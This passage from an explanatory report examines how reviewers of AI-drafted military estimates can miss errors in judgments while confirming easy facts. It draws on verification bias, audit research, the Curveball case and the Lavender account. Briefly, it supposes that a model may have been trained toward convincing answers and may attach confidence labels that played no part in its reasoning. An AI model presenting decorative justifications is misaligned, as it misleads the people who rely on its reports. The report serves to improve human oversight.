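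Omissions are the clearest example of what a clean spot check can miss. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor writes to a company's customers to confirm the debts recorded in its accounts. Even if every customer confirms, the auditor learns nothing about debts the company left out. To look for missing sales, the auditor should start with documents outside the sales records, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment appears as a sale.

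If a patrol reported bridging equipment upstream of both bridges and the model left that report out of the draft, the estimate would contain no false statement about the equipment for the reviewer to find. All 40 claims could be true and the regiment could still cross where nobody expects it. The reviewer could find the missing report by drawing reports at random from the log and looking for each one in the draft. This would work only for information that reached the log, and it would not reveal a possibility that neither the patrols nor the model had considered.

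### A group that nobody verifies

Medical researchers have studied what happens when checked items differ from unchecked ones. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable procedure, such as a biopsy. That procedure may be expensive, painful or dangerous, so doctors often reserve it for patients who have tested positive. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe the error this can cause, which is called partial verification bias. In one of their examples, doctors scan patients with cancer of the oesophagus to see whether it has spread. If the scan shows a hotspot, they can take tissue from it, but if it shows none, they don't know where to take tissue from.

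*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) works through an invented study of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A test detects 80 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, is 80 percent. It also gives 90 healthy people a positive result. Doctors verify everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative.

| | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
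| All patients | 170 | 830 |
| Verified and found sick | 80 | 2 |
| Verified and found healthy | 90 | 81 |
| Never verified | 0 | 747 |

Researchers who used only the verified patients would count 82 sick people, of whom the test detected 80, and would report a sensitivity of 98 percent. They would leave out most of the sick people the test missed.

A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 uses the verified patients in each group to estimate how many people in the whole group are sick. In Alonzo's example, two of the 83 verified negatives were sick. If the same proportion holds for all 830 negatives, 20 of them are sick, and the sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 percent. When Alonzo applies the correction to a study of heart scans in which only 78 of 487 patients had their diagnosis verified, the estimated sensitivity falls from 74 to 24 percent.

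The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, doctors' choice of whom to verify did not depend on who was sick. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test this assumption because the necessary data are missing. The brigade's reviewer can meet the same requirement for her lookup claims by randomly choosing which ones to check.

The correction also needs some verified patients in each group. If doctors had verified none of the 830 patients who tested negative, there would be no data for estimating how many of them were sick. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 830, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 100 down to 9 percent. Verifying more patients who tested positive would not narrow this range.

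The reviewer's judgments are in the same position as those 830 patients. To estimate the number of errors in the draft, she would multiply the error rate she found in each kind of claim by the number of claims of that kind:

30 × (0/20) + 10 × (0/0)

The spot check suggests that the lookup claims contain no errors, though the sample is small enough that there could be up to two. The judgments could contain anywhere from zero to ten. She can estimate that number by assuming a correlation between errors in the two kinds of claim, as in the table of error rates, but the estimate will depend heavily on her assumption.

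Verifying a few members of the neglected group makes the calculation possible but leaves it unreliable. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe 500 imaginary patients, 400 of whom test negative. Doctors verify 40 of the 400. The corrected sensitivity is 77 percent if two of the 40 are sick, 87 percent if one is, and 100 percent if none are, so one patient's result can change the estimate by 10 points or more. A published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent after finding no sick patients among the verified negatives. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one sick patient in that group would have lowered it to 70 percent.

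The same is true of the ten judgments. Suppose the reviewer could verify two of them, drawn at random, and both were right. At 95 percent confidence, she could rule out eight or more errors among the ten, but she could not rule out seven.

She may instead be able to give the judgments a weaker check, for example by asking another officer whether they seem sound. Medical researchers often similarly use a second-best procedure for patients who cannot have the best one. De Groot and colleagues re-examined a study in which doctors tested whether patients could fully straighten an injured elbow, to rule out a fracture. Patients who failed the test were due an X-ray, while those who passed were due a telephone call a week or so later. The original researchers combined the two kinds of follow-up as if they were equivalent. But 181 of the patients who passed had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues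 used these X-rays to estimate what X-rays would have shown for everyone, the share of passes that were correct fell below the 97 percent that the original researchers wanted.

They recommend reporting each kind of verification separately. For the brigade, the reviewer would write that she had confirmed 20 of 30 lookup claims against maps, tables and logs, and that a second officer had read and agreed with the ten judgments. If she wrote only that she had checked 30 of the 40 claims, the commander could not tell that ten of those checks were one officer's opinion.

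## What have financial auditors learned about checking estimates?

An auditor can verify a sampled payment by finding the paperwork behind it. But company accounts also contain figures that no paperwork can verify, such as the value of a building when nothing similar has sold recently. Accountants also call these figures estimates, and like military estimates, they combine facts that anyone can look up with assumptions about the future. Researchers have interviewed auditors about how they check these estimates and have run experiments on how to check them better.

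### Testing a value that has no market price

Fair value is roughly the price an asset would fetch if its owner sold it today. American accounting rules sort fair values into three levels by how subjective their inputs are. Level 3, the most subjective, covers assets with little or no observable market activity. Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney (2012), in *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure on Planning*, based an experiment on one such asset, a rental property that its owner valued at $10.6 million using a discounted cash flow model. This model forecasts the property's income and reduces each future year's amount to what it is worth today.

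An auditor who tests the owner's calculation has three jobs:

1. **Trace the inputs.** Auditors call this vouching, which means tracing a figure back to the document it came from, such as a signed lease.
2. **Recompute the model.** This shows whether the formulas and the arithmetic are right.
3. **Judge the assumptions.** These include how fast rents will grow and how much to discount future income for risk and delay.

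Vouching and recomputing can both succeed when the value is badly wrong. A simplified model with invented inputs shows how. If the property earns *C* next year, its income then grows at rate *g* forever, and the discount rate is *r*, its value is

*V* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

Suppose the leases and bills indicate an income of $742,000 next year, and the owner assumes a discount rate of 9 percent and growth of 2 percent. The estimated value is $742,000 / (0.09 - 0.02), or $10.6 million. The table shows how much this estimate overstates the value if growth turns out lower.

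| True growth rate | Value of the property | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | $10,600,000 | None |
| 1.8% | $10,306,000 | $294,000 |
| 1.5% | $9,893,000 | $707,000 |
| 1.0% | $9,275,000 | $1,325,000 |

In the experiment, errors totalling $250,000 counted as material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. An error of a fifth of a percentage point in the growth rate changes the value by more than that. The value is just as sensitive to the discount rate, because it depends only on the difference between the two rates. The auditor could trace the $742,000 to the leases and repeat the division without finding anything wrong, whichever row of the table is correct.

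To judge the growth rate, the auditor has to look outside the model. According to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff guide for firms that audit smaller companies, the auditor should ask whether the company has a reasonable basis for each significant assumption. The assumption should also fit economic conditions, the company's plans and experience, and the assumptions behind its other estimates. An owner who expected rents to rise in this building and fall in the one next door would need to explain the difference.

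Under the same guide, auditors can check an estimate without starting from the owner's calculation. They can develop their own estimate and compare the two, or look at later events, such as a sale of the property soon after the date of the accounts.

### Checking management's model piece by piece

In practice, the 24 very experienced auditors interviewed for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) overwhelmingly chose to audit complex estimates by testing the details of management's estimate. They described verifying its elements one at a time instead of critically analysing the whole. They also reported problems that fit this approach. Auditors failed to notice when an estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with conditions outside it, and they relied too heavily on specialists to find and challenge the critical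 assumptions.

According to Maksymov and colleagues, an earlier version of the study also drew on the US regulator's inspection reports from 2008 and 2009. It suggested that auditors treat the task as verification when they should be evaluating the estimate.

Griffith and colleagues argue that auditors make this mistake in good faith, not out of laziness, because they use procedures that work well for accounts with little uncertainty, where tracing each item to a document is enough. Auditing standards and firms' policies emphasise verifying management's model, and regulators' inspections reinforce the habit. Firms also divide the necessary knowledge between auditors and valuation specialists. This is an interpretation of what 24 people said about their work, not a test of causes, but it would explain why capable auditors keep making the same mistake.

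Maksymov and colleagues suggest another pressure on auditors to skimp on assumptions, which is that doing so is less likely to get them into trouble. A supervisor or inspector can repeat a calculation and catch a mistake in it, but would struggle to prove that an auditor had thought too little about a growth rate. Their experiment did not test this directly, and participants budgeted more time for procedures whose quality a supervisor would find hard to verify than for the others, though nobody knew how much time either kind needed.

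Heavily quantified evidence can also draw attention away from the assumptions. Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017), in *Use of high quantification evidence in fair value audits*, examined how auditors planned to test subjective inputs, meaning those that management had chosen at its own discretion. When a high-risk client supplied highly quantified evidence, auditors gave a smaller proportion of their effort to these inputs. After a regulator's alert reminded them to concentrate on inputs open to management bias, they increased their overall effort, but the tendency remained. They may therefore have spent more hours on the subjective inputs, though still too small a share of their time. Joe and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by supplying plenty of figures to distract its auditors.

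The problem has persisted despite much attention from regulators and researchers. In May 2025, PCAOB staff listed the most common failures they had seen when inspecting firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors did not evaluate significant assumptions "beyond vouching to external and internal data". Some only asked management questions or repeated the calculations, and others never identified which assumptions were significant. The list gives no frequencies, so it doesn't show whether these failures have become rarer since 2008, and it may not apply to audits of large companies.

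Auditors who hire a specialist still have to use what the specialist finds. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists in Audits of Fair Values* (Griffith and Hammersley, 2019) draws on interviews with 28 auditors and 14 valuation specialists. The specialists did many of the hardest parts of the work, while the auditors kept responsibility for the overall conclusion. When finishing an audit, some auditors edited the specialists' work, deleted material they considered unnecessary, or dismissed issues the specialists had raised.

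Specialists still seem to help. Griffith and Hammersley cite two other studies that linked specialists' involvement to more proposals to correct a client's estimate. This may be because specialists take part more often when the auditor develops an independent estimate, which would make it hard to separate the benefit of expertise from the benefit of a better method.

### Trust carried over from other estimates

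An auditor may also accept a weak assumption because the company's other figures were right. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright asked 63 senior auditors to assess the discount rate for a new level 3 investment. A lower rate makes an investment look more valuable, and management wanted 11 percent. To support this figure, it named three supposedly comparable companies. The closest match used 14.5 percent, a weaker match 10.5 percent, and the weakest 9 percent.

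Some of the auditors read that management's past valuations of other investments had needed no correction. The rest read that management had been forced to reduce its past valuations substantially. The auditors who read about the accurate record chose an average rate of 12.38 percent, compared with 14.03 percent for those who read about the inaccurate one. They also rated the weakest match as a more reasonable comparison (3.45 out of 7, compared with 2.30). The company could report an average gain of $6.7 million on the investment at the first group's rates and $3.7 million at the second group's.

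Before the experiment, ten audit partners assessed the investment without knowing management's record, and all chose a rate of 14 percent or more. After they read about the record, all ten said it would not change their view of the comparison companies, and nine said it would not change their rate.

A company's record is a sensible guide to how closely to look, and the auditors planned to scrutinise the company with the poor record more. On a scale where 5 meant the usual amount of scrutiny, their planned scrutiny averaged 6.57 for that company and 5.33 for the one with the good record. So the auditors who accepted the weak comparison more readily thought they were being about as careful as usual. A second experiment, in which the record concerned obsolete stock instead of investments, had similar results.

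This result is closer to the partial-checking trap than most of the research on AI, because accuracy on one matter changed how people interpreted the evidence on another. However, the auditors had read about the earlier accuracy rather than checking it themselves. The earlier valuations were also judgments, so they should have been a better guide to the new one than a bridge's load limit is to an enemy's timetable. There was no group of senior auditors without a record, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from trust in the good record and how much from suspicion of the bad one. The partners' rates suggest that trust explains much of it, but the partners had far more experience than the senior auditors.

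### Remedies that researchers have tested

One easy remedy is to reword the question. Auditing standards usually tell auditors to assess whether an assumption is reasonable, and an auditor who looks for support will generally find some. Maksymov and colleagues tested the opposite wording on 49 audit managers from two of the four largest accounting firms, who had almost 11 years' experience on average. Each manager budgeted time for 15 procedures for auditing the $10.6 million property. Half saw procedures such as assessing whether management's past forecasts had been accurate, and the others saw procedures such as assessing whether those forecasts had *not* been accurate.

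The managers also rated how well a supervisor could verify the quality of the work on each procedure. Recalculating a total would typically rate high, and judging an assumption low. The table shows the average hours they budgeted for each procedure.

| Procedures | Positive wording | Negative wording | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verifiable | 1.76 hours | 2.02 hours | 0.26 hours |
| Less verifiable | 2.31 hours | 3.06 hours | 0.75 hours |

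The negative wording added almost three times as many hours to the less verifiable procedures as to the more verifiable ones. This was a 32 percent increase over the time already budgeted for the less verifiable procedures, compared with 15 percent for the others. Most of the extra effort went to the work where a missed problem would be hardest for others to detect.

The managers did not seem to realise that the wording had influenced them. Twenty-seven of the 49 said the wording would make no difference to their plans, yet their budgets showed the same pattern. Among those who thought it would matter, more expected the positive wording to require extra work than expected the negative wording to.

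Time pressure had the opposite effect. When a partner asked the managers to find savings, they cut the average from 2.55 to 2.00 hours per procedure. Maksymov and colleagues had predicted that the less verifiable procedures would be cut most, but found no significant difference. The whole programme came to about 26 hours with positive wording and high pressure, compared with about 42 hours with negative wording and low pressure.

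These are planned hours, and nobody measured whether the extra time would have exposed a wrong assumption. The managers did not rate the remaining risk of error significantly lower when they budgeted more hours. The figures come from a 2012 draft of the study, which later appeared in a journal as *Budgeting audit time* (2018). *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* offers some evidence on auditors' judgment. Sceptical language in the task improved their judgments of whether an estimate was reasonable, and kept them more concerned about it than conventional language did.

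Another remedy tries to change how auditors think before they begin. Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which someone is still weighing a choice, from an implemental mindset, in which someone is carrying out a decision. An auditor working through a list of procedures may easily slip into the implemental one. *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) reports that prompting a deliberative mindset made auditors better at identifying unreasonable estimates. They found and used more of the contradictory information scattered across the audit. Further analyses indicated that the prompt changed how they thought and not only how hard they worked.

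That result addresses the weakness in piecemeal checking quite directly, but the auditors' files contained contradictory information. The prompt would help less if an auditor's files contained nothing that conflicted with a bad assumption.

Changing what auditors have to document can also help. Auditors often begin with a preference for supporting management's figures, which affects how they interpret evidence against them. *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions* (Austin, Hammersley and Ricci, 2019) compared auditors who focused on documenting evidence for their preliminary conclusion with others who focused on documenting evidence both for and against it. The second group wrote less dismissively about contradictory evidence, evaluated a biased estimate better, and took better follow-up action.

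A narrower prompt has also worked. Backof, Carpenter and Thayer (2018), in *Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that auditors were better at resisting management's more aggressive assumptions after a prompt to consider how management had arrived at a particular assumption. For the rental property, this would mean asking where the 2 percent came from before asking whether it sounds right.

*An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks in an audit environment*, however, found that a deliberative mindset helped auditors reach sceptical judgments, while an implemental one helped them act on their doubts. Prompting a reviewer to deliberate might therefore make her better at seeing a problem but slower to raise it. *A study of auditors professional skepticism* only partly supports the idea that mindsets are useful.

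None of these prompts changes how sceptical auditors are evaluated afterwards. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019) repeated an earlier experiment on how evaluators judge audit staff. The evaluators rewarded staff whose appropriate scepticism uncovered a misstatement, but penalised staff whose equally appropriate scepticism found nothing wrong. An attempt to reduce this penalty failed. Many assumptions will survive a proper challenge, so staff who regularly challenge them can expect to be penalised for some work they did well.

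### How far the comparison with an AI draft goes

The brigade's reviewer is in much the same position as an auditor checking management's model. Confirming the load limits is like vouching, checking a march time is like recomputing the model, and testing the four-day claim is like judging the growth rate.

Earlier research reviewed by Maksymov and colleagues found that auditors have difficulty thinking of alternative assumptions once they have seen the client's. An officer who has just read "at least four days" may have the same difficulty thinking of reasons why it might be two. If precise figures draw auditors' effort away from subjective inputs, they may do the same to the officer, since a model's draft can easily contain dozens of them.

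The comparison is weaker on motives. Managers may profit from a high valuation, so an auditor often knows which way an error is likely to go and can look for errors in that direction, such as a discount rate that is too low. A language model has no financial stake in its estimate of the enemy's timetable. Training may have rewarded it for convincing answers, as the experiments on human feedback suggest, but the reviewer cannot tell from this whether four days is too long or too short. Sceptical wording might therefore help her less than it helps an auditor who already suspects a particular bias.

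Auditors also face penalties that staff officers do not. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* (2026) describes record fines on auditors and audit firms in earlier years, although the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, brought no enforcement actions against audit firms in 2025. Liability may be part of the reason auditors fall into piecemeal checking, because a file full of traced figures is easier to defend than an opinion about growth. The auditors' habit therefore doesn't show that staff officers will do worse. Officers who don't have to worry about liability might find it easier to spend the hour on the timetable.

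Outside inspection can likewise both expose weak checking and reinforce it. Auditors examine management's work, and the regulator inspects theirs. Those inspections revealed that auditors often stop at vouching. A headquarters that reviews AI drafts may have nobody inspecting its reviews, so it could repeat the same mistake for years without finding out. But Griffith and colleagues argue that the way audits are inspected reinforces piecemeal verification, so inspecting staff reviews would help only if the inspectors asked how the reviewer had tested the judgments.

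The biggest practical difference may be access to the people whose intentions are in question. When an assumption depends on what a company means to do, the PCAOB guide directs auditors to consider the company's written plans, its reasons, its ability to follow through, and whether it has carried out its stated intentions before. An auditor can ask for the budget and the board minutes. The brigade's reviewer may have reports on the regiment's past behavior and on whether it has the boats and ammunition to cross, but the regiment's commander will not show her his orders, and any reasons he gives in public may be meant to deceive her.

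## How does the problem appear in intelligence and military staff work?

In 2002, American intelligence agencies had to judge whether Iraq was making biological weapons. Much of their information came from a man they could not question. They confirmed a good deal of what he said, but his central claim was false.

### The source called Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq made biological agents in mobile production units. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him.

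In the late 1990s the agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In their joint estimate of October 2002, they stated with "high confidence" that it had them, largely because of Curveball's reports. After the invasion, an American-led search team found no evidence of mobile production units and concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

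In December 2002, a CIA aide summarised the reasons for believing Curveball. One was that his descriptions were detailed and technical. The table lists the others.

| Support for his account | What it could show | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence confirmed the existence or layout of sites he described | He knew about the sites | Whether anyone made weapons there |
| UN inspectors had found military documents that discussed mobile fermentation | Iraq had considered the idea | Whether Iraq acted on it |
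| US contractors replicated the design and found that it worked | Such a unit was feasible | Whether Iraq had one |
| A second émigré reported that a mobile facility had filled munitions | Somebody else told a similar story | Whether either man was telling the truth |

Little is known about the contractors' test. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reports that the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg noticed a cryptic reference to the test in an official inquiry's report. He wrote that questions about the assessment of the mobile units remained unanswered.

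At a heated meeting that December, a CIA operations officer argued that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to a place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also suspected that some of his knowledge could have come from public sources. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed.

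The officer was right about the sites, but the documents and the contractors' test were evidence of more than access to a place. They suggested that Iraq might want mobile production and could build it. But the agencies' judgment depended on Iraq having built it, which nobody had confirmed.

In the October estimate, the agencies called Curveball "credible". An official inquiry in 2005 found that they had apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, while an ordinary reader would take the word to mean he was generally reliable. The brigade's reviewer makes a similar leap when she concludes from 20 correct facts that the drafter is reliable.

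The estimate also attributed the claim about mobile units to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them, and two of the other sources had supplied one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another source a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts still used it. A CIA division chief who had heard doubts about Curveball later told the inquiry that he had assumed other reporting supported the case. A reader who saw several sources agree could not tell that the judgment depended almost entirely on one man.

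### A failed check and the wrong conclusion

Curveball's account did fail one easy check. He had described the path the mobile units took through a particular site, but satellite images showed a wall across that path. Two foreign intelligence services pointed this out in 2001. American analysts set the problem aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. They resembled the control-room operators who noticed a reading that contradicted their automated aid and trusted the aid anyway.

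Analysts also explained away the failure to find the mobile units. In one CIA memorandum, the author took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the units were well hidden. By that reasoning, a search could support the claim that the units existed but could never count against it.

The Curveball case only partly fits the partial-checking trap, in which every check a reviewer makes comes out clean. The 2005 inquiry mainly blamed strong assumptions about Iraq's intentions, which led analysts to accept Curveball's reports as sufficient evidence. The corroboration made those assumptions easier to keep. Once they wrongly believed that Iraq was hiding biological weapons, some analysts also became more certain that it was hiding chemical ones.

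Checking his knowledge of weapons work would have taken much more work. He claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident, so an American official met him once, in May 2000, to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, German intelligence later refused to certify his information or give the CIA the original transcripts of its conversations with him. Officials disagree about how clearly the CIA's leaders were told of the doubts.

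Ordinary facts about his job and travel finally discredited him. After the invasion, investigators learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office had started the secret programme. Travel records confirmed that he had been abroad during the 1998 accident. Whether a man was in Iraq on a certain date is a lookup claim, but American analysts could not look it up until they had access to Iraq. The CIA questioned him directly in March 2004 and withdrew his reports.

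The Curveball case is only loosely comparable to an AI draft, because Curveball was a source who invented evidence, perhaps to win asylum, and human analysts wrote the estimate. But the analysts still had to decide how far to trust the claims they could not confirm, based on the accuracy of those they could.

### What the American standards require

The 2002 estimate helped bring about new rules. According to research from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, the estimate expressed confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to examine whether analysts properly express uncertainty. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence and explain its basis.

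Under the current version, which ODNI issued in 2015 and has since amended, analysts must keep likelihood and confidence apart. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for the judgment is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The brigade's draft might state that the regiment is likely to need at least four days, then state in a separate sentence that confidence is low because only one report describes the regiment's ammunition. The commander would then know both the odds and how easily a new report could change them.

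The directive applies to the US intelligence community, so it may not cover a brigade staff's estimate, but it is still a useful standard for a reviewer. The table shows what she could check if the draft followed it.

| What the drafter must do | What the reviewer can confirm | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | The draft labels them, and the cited reports contain the evidence | Whether the judgments are right |
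| Explain uncertainty | The draft gives a likelihood and reasons for it | Whether the reasons justify that likelihood |
| Describe the sources | The draft covers their access, possible motives and age | Whether a source is lying |
| Assess plausible alternatives | The draft discusses other explanations | Whether the true explanation is among them |

These rules would have made some faults in the 2002 estimate easier to spot. Analysts now have to explain any change from an earlier judgment, such as the change from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them. They should acknowledge significant contrary information, which would include the wall. ODNI also encourages them to state which sources matter most to the key judgments, and to do that honestly in 2002 they would have had to name one man. But analysts could have done all of this and still concluded that Iraq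 had the weapons.

Agencies must regularly evaluate a selection of their products against the directive, and ODNI runs a wider evaluation programme across the agencies. An evaluator can judge the sourcing, argument and clarity from the document alone. Accuracy is one of the nine standards for analysts' work, but evaluators can often judge it only once they know what happened. Under the directive, analysts should therefore be precise about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can later check whether they were right. They should also not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

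A reviewer may learn less from a draft's compliance with analytic standards when a language model wrote it. An analyst who has to explain her confidence may discover that she has little reason for it. A model can produce a label, a confidence level and two alternatives on request, and these may have played no part in how it reached its conclusion. The reviewer should therefore treat them as things to test. If the draft bases low confidence on a single report, the reviewer can check the log to see whether there is only one.

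### How armed forces use language models

The Pentagon has made language models widely available through a platform called GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon has mandated the platform's use and placed technical experts in operational units to help them adopt it (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Officials use AI for some important documents, including reports to lawmakers (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

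A count of AI users does not show how many of them draft estimates with AI. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) describes a Pentagon with little visible sign of a revolution in office work. The staff college trial by Weist and Kepley is still the clearest account of models drafting estimates.

Other uses of AI resemble drafting estimates. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that US national security agencies are exploring AI systems that advise commanders under pressure and generate courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. A Pentagon team built an agent that helps officials write spot reports, brief accounts of an event. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the team's leader said the agent cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

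A spot report should consist mostly of lookup claims, but a model that combines several records can easily produce a judgment. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, in which an AI system has access to a military organization's maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployments. Someone asks it which units will probably have readiness problems in the next 60 days. No single document contains the answer, so the system infers it. Lee worries that the answer may be more secret than the records behind it. A reviewer could also confirm every record and still have no document against which to check the prediction.

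### What review the services prescribe

US Army doctrine writers also draft with AI. Doctrine, the manuals that explain how the Army fights, differs from an estimate but also mixes facts with expert judgment. *Army using AI to update doctrine* (Sampson, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged the technology is far from perfect and cannot be used without human judgment. The article is a press account of an official release, and it does not specify which claims a writer has to check or how.

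Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, told the Army that the models sometimes make up information. He recommended treating a model like "a resourceful and motivated young officer" who may not know everything. This is sensible advice if it makes people check the model's work. But it could also encourage them to trust the model's judgment because its details are right, which might be reasonable with a young officer.

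Doctrine writers may also have to review work outside their own field. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* notes that they are not necessarily experts in each subject they cover. The same AI tools are becoming available to doctrine writers at the Army's intelligence centre in Arizona.

None of these accounts contains an official rule requiring reviewers to treat an AI draft's judgments differently from its facts, though a unit's own procedures or classified guidance may include one. Without such a rule, two reviewers could both report that they had exercised human judgment, even if one had spent the time checking the map and the other had spent it assessing the enemy's predicted timetable.

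### What trials have measured

The published results are mostly about speed. The Pentagon team that built the spot-report agent also built one with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Scale AI, which sells its product, makes a similar claim about planning at the US military's Pacific and European commands in an advertisement titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Weist and Kepley also timed their agents.

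The spot-report agent saves about 18 and a half minutes of drafting time per report. If an official then needed ten minutes to trace the report's contents to their sources, more than half of that saving would disappear. A headquarters that counts only drafting time therefore has an incentive to keep the review short, and a short review will tend to cover the claims that are quick to check.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* points out that common tests of language models, which measure factual recall, reasoning and programming, suit military planning poorly because planning rarely has a single correct answer. A military service that chose a model for its high score on factual questions, and then trusted it to assess an enemy, would make the brigade reviewer's mistake on a larger scale.

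*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan military operations, describes the evaluation of these models as an open question. Earlier military research focused more on how models behave, such as whether they escalate a simulated crisis, than on whether they are competent. The developers of one system, COA-GPT, gave a model excerpts from doctrine and had it generate courses of action. They judged these plans by the results of simulated battles, not by whether the plans followed doctrine. A plan could win a simulated battle even if its assessment of the enemy would have been wrong in a real one.

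In *MA-Bench*, graders apply criteria written by experts and give no credit for fluent prose. Serious failures weigh more heavily in the score, and some can act as a veto. This suits an estimate better than counting correct claims, because one wrong key judgment can mislead the commander. But the test measures the quality of a model's work, not whether an officer reviewing it would notice a serious failure.

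None of this work measured which errors military staff catch in a model's draft, so none compared how well they catch errors in lookup claims and in judgments. Such a trial may exist, perhaps unpublished or classified. The available evidence on what reviewers miss comes from peer review, control rooms and laboratory tasks, and it is uncertain how well it applies to a trained intelligence officer who knows the enemy and the ground.

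### The disputed account of Lavender

The most detailed public account of hurried human review in a military setting is about a list of targets, not a drafted estimate. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a machine-learning system called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It does not appear to have been a language model, and it produced ratings rather than an argument that a reviewer could read.

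According to these officers, review of the people whom Lavender marked as junior militants often consisted of confirming that the target was male. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person. The officers reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. They could tell a person's sex by listening to a voice, but not whether a man was a militant. If their account is right, the check caught women listed by mistake but did not catch men who weren't militants.

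A simple calculation shows how little such a check could prove. Let *q* be the share of marked people who really are militants, all of them men, and let *m* be the share of wrongly marked people who are men. The probability that someone who passes the check is a militant is

*P* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*)

The officers said the system was right about 90 percent of the time. If half of the people it wrongly marked were men, confirming that a marked person was a man would raise the probability that the system was right about him from 90 to about 95 percent. If nine-tenths were men, the probability would rise only to 91 percent. These shares are invented, but the most dangerous errors for this method are the ones it cannot detect, which here are the men who were wrongly marked.

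The officers said the 90 percent figure came from intelligence staff manually checking a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff checked whether each person belonged to Hamas, not just the facts that were easier to verify. If 90 percent of a sample of 300 were correct, the true rate would be between about 86 and 93 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The army then approved wide use of the system, even though this result meant that about one in ten of the people it marked was not a militant.

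That sample also described only the list from which staff had drawn it. One officer said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower ratings, and that at times the definition of a militant became broader. If the sample came first, both changes would have added people who could not have been in it. A larger share of them could well have been civilians, in which case the 90 percent figure would no longer have applied.

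The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify each target. In a statement to the *Guardian*, with which the magazine had shared its findings (Fortune, 2024), the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom it could attack.

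Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That criticism does not establish how officers reviewed the results. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the Israeli systems. The officers and the military disagree about what the system did, but part of their dispute is about whether practice matched the rules. Even if a directive required an independent examination of every target, a record that each examination took place would not show whether an analyst had studied the evidence or only listened to a voice.

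## How can a review reach the hard claims?

A reviewer can learn a lot about the four-day claim without seeing the enemy's orders. She might find that it depends on a report someone has since corrected, or that nothing in the log contradicts it. Neither finding shows whether the claim is true, so she needs a way to examine judgments without presenting them as confirmed.

### An hour with the 40-claim estimate

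The brigade's reviewer spent her hour looking up 20 claims, at about three minutes each. She could instead divide the hour like this, though the times are only illustrative:

1. Before opening the draft, she reads the latest reports and writes down how likely she thinks an attack is, how soon it could come and at which bridge (6 minutes).
2. She reads the draft, sorts its claims into lookup claims and judgments, and marks the key judgments (5 minutes).
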